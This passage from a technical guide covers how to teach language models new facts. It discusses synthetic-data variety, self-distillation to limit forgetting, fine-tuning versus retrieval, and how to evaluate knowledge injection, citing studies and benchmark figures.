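More text also helps if it stays varied. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose from 58.2% to 70.7% when they increased the number of synthetic texts per passage from 5 to 27. Their own method uses seven fixed prompts, which ask for texts such as a case study or a discussion between two readers. With equal amounts of text, it matched or beat more complicated methods, including EntiGraph and Active Reading. Text generators trained by reinforcement learning did well at small volumes, but their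 output became repetitive as the volume grew, and the gains diminished.

Some kinds of variety help more than others. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same articles as Yang and colleagues and up to 700 million synthetic tokens. Training on a mix of three kinds of synthetic document was barely better than training on the best kind alone. A half-and-half mix of documents and synthetic questions did much better, and accuracy kept rising with the amount of data, reaching 67.0%.

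The questions seem to teach the model how to recall what it has read. Even adding questions about unrelated medical records worked better than training on documents alone, although questions about the right articles helped more. Accuracy was poor unless the answers included a short explanation. Han and colleagues suspect this is why synthetic questions did worse in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

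Producing this much synthetic text is expensive. Han and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 102 times as much synthetic text as original text to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as much. Cheaper methods are appearing. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts random input tokens during training to replace some of the variety in synthetic text, and works best when combined with paraphrases. *DKL* (2026) reports that its results with a small set of synthetic questions differed by only 2.24% from those with a set eight times as large.

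A large collection is also harder to teach than a small one. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles, the model answered far fewer of the original questions. They recovered the loss by raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and mixing in much more general text. These changes also restored performance on a broader set of questions. Nobody yet knows why general text helps a model learn specific facts. General text made up an even larger share of the OLMo 2 run, 80%, so a large share is evidently not enough by itself.

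Lin and colleagues then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, which produced a trillion tokens. Training on these tokens raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from 7.3% to 23.5%. The new score was competitive with those of much larger models of the time, but well below the 66.3% that a model reached on a subset of the test after training on only the relevant articles.

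### Learning new facts with less forgetting

Even if a model learns the new facts, it may lose old ones. Kaplan and colleagues reduced this loss with self-distillation, which works as follows:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a copy (the teacher) and keep it fixed.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities depart from the teacher's.

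For one answer token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(a) + \lambda\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\tau \,\|\, q_\tau\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the training answer, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities from the teacher and the model in training. The subscript means that both use temperature $\tau$. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Kaplan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

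The teacher doesn't know where Benedict is either, so it may seem that the penalty should stop the model from learning. A simplified case shows why it doesn't. With $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, the loss is lowest when

$$q(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[y=a] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(y),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=a]$ is 1 for the training answer and 0 for any other. If the teacher gives Louisiana 40%, Texas 20% and Hubbard almost nothing, the model ends up with 50% for Hubbard, 20% for Louisiana and 10% for Texas. The new answer comes first, and the others keep their relative order. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing Hubbard towards 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, the training answer still gets at least half the probability at the lowest loss.

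This suggests that an application sampling its answers at temperature 1 could give the old guess quite often, a problem that accuracy on the top answer would not show.

In the main experiment, self-distillation cut the fall on held-out known facts from about 15 points to 2. Penalties on changes to the parameters themselves did much less:

| Method, at its best setting | Held-out known facts correct | New facts correct |
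|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (pulls parameters towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy's parameters | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects parameters important for known facts) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation directly limits changes to the model's answers, whereas a parameter penalty limits how far the parameters move, whatever the effect on the answers. Another experiment, on 10,000 invented places, supports this distinction. Applying the distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, 0.05% of the vocabulary, limited forgetting to about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points, the same as ordinary SFT. The protection therefore comes from preserving the probabilities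 of plausible answers, which are also the most likely to displace a known fact through interference.

The teacher has to be a copy of the model saved after it has learned the format but before it begins to forget, which rules out copies from later epochs. Using a copy from before any fine-tuning slowed learning and gave the worst accuracy on held-out facts. With a good teacher, the method also worked in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They finished 2–3 points below copies trained only on known facts, while the gap with ordinary SFT was 11–12 points.

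On the Alpaca instruction data, the small model answered 85.2% of held-out factual questions correctly after self-distillation and 79.5% after ordinary SFT, a difference of only 13 answers out of 229. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's responses to the reference answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT. That gap is too small to mean much, since the untrained model's score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% when the test was repeated. The researchers did not check whether the model had learned any new facts from Alpaca.

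Kaplan and colleagues tested the new facts only with the training questions. Their method protects old knowledge, but there is no evidence that it makes new knowledge easier to use. Combining the method with varied documents would be a natural next experiment.

### Supplying the fact when the user asks

A developer can also supply the fact in the prompt instead of training the model on it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system splits documents into passages, finds those most relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can take the answer from the passages without having to remember it.

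*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) was an early comparison of the two approaches. Han and colleagues cite it as evidence that retrieval is hard to beat, and Yang and colleagues note that training on paraphrases brought no consistent improvement in that study. A year later, Yang and colleagues' own results narrowed the gap between training and retrieval. On the 4,609 questions, Llama 3 8B scored 56.2% after EntiGraph training, 60.4% with retrieval and no extra training, and 62.6% with both.

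By 2026, training could outperform retrieval. Han and colleagues' best method did so in five of six combinations of model and test, with an average relative gain of 2.6%. The exception was Qwen3 8B on questions about company filings. Combining the trained models with retrieval gave a larger gain, 9.1% over retrieval alone. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) likewise cites earlier work in which fine-tuning and retrieval complemented each other.

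These comparisons understate how well retrieval can work with a stronger model, because small models make poor use of retrieved text. In Yang and colleagues' test, the search found the right article for 99.6% of questions, yet Llama 3 8B answered only 60.4% correctly. GPT-4 scored 86.1% when it had the whole article. Lin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 66% after Active Reading, and the base model scored the same with the right article in its prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model with the article scored 90.6%.

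Retrieval is usually better for facts that change often, since updating a document is much easier than retraining a model. It also suits a handful of facts, because it makes little sense to generate hundreds of texts about Benedict if one sentence in the prompt is enough.

Training facts into the parameters is worthwhile mainly when the collection is stable and heavily used. Lin and colleagues point out that retrieval needs an index, longer prompts and more time per answer. Retrieval can also fail on indirect questions, where the user's wording doesn't match the right passage. For example, someone might ask how two products differ in their assumptions about customers when no single document discusses both. Even with the right passage in the prompt, the model may answer incorrectly. Wu and colleagues note that models don't reliably follow supplied text that contradicts what they learned in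 pre-training.

### Testing whether it worked

The developer should write open questions in several new wordings, including reversed ones, and keep all of them out of the synthetic text.

To test whether the model can make inferences from new facts, the developer has to search the synthetic text for the conclusions as well as the questions. For example, asking which state Benedict is in tests only memory if a generated document contains the answer, "Minnesota". The developer should test the model with and without written-out reasoning steps, and compare the scores with those on similar questions built from facts the model already knew.

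The test for damage needs facts that the model already knew, that were held out of training, and that concern subjects similar to the new ones, because interference is worst for those facts. A developer who teaches a model about small towns should test it on other towns. The OLMo 2 result is a reason to also run general benchmarks, in every language the users speak.

Testing whether a model refuses appropriately takes two sets of questions. The first covers towns that appear in neither the new documents nor, as far as anyone can tell, the model's earlier training text, so the model should say it doesn't know. The second covers facts the model has learned, to catch needless refusals. Yang and colleagues ran a related check by asking models to summarize articles from memory. When they requested more detail, the model trained on the original articles added mostly false claims, while the EntiGraph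 model added more of the important true claims and few false ones.

Finally, part of any improvement may come from practice with the format. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that SFT can make this effect hard to distinguish from new knowledge. A developer can measure the effect by leaving a random tenth of the new facts out of all training and asking about them in the same way. If accuracy on the omitted facts rises from 5% to 15% while accuracy on the taught facts rises from 5% to 60%, about 10 of the 55 points gained on the taught facts did not come from learning them.
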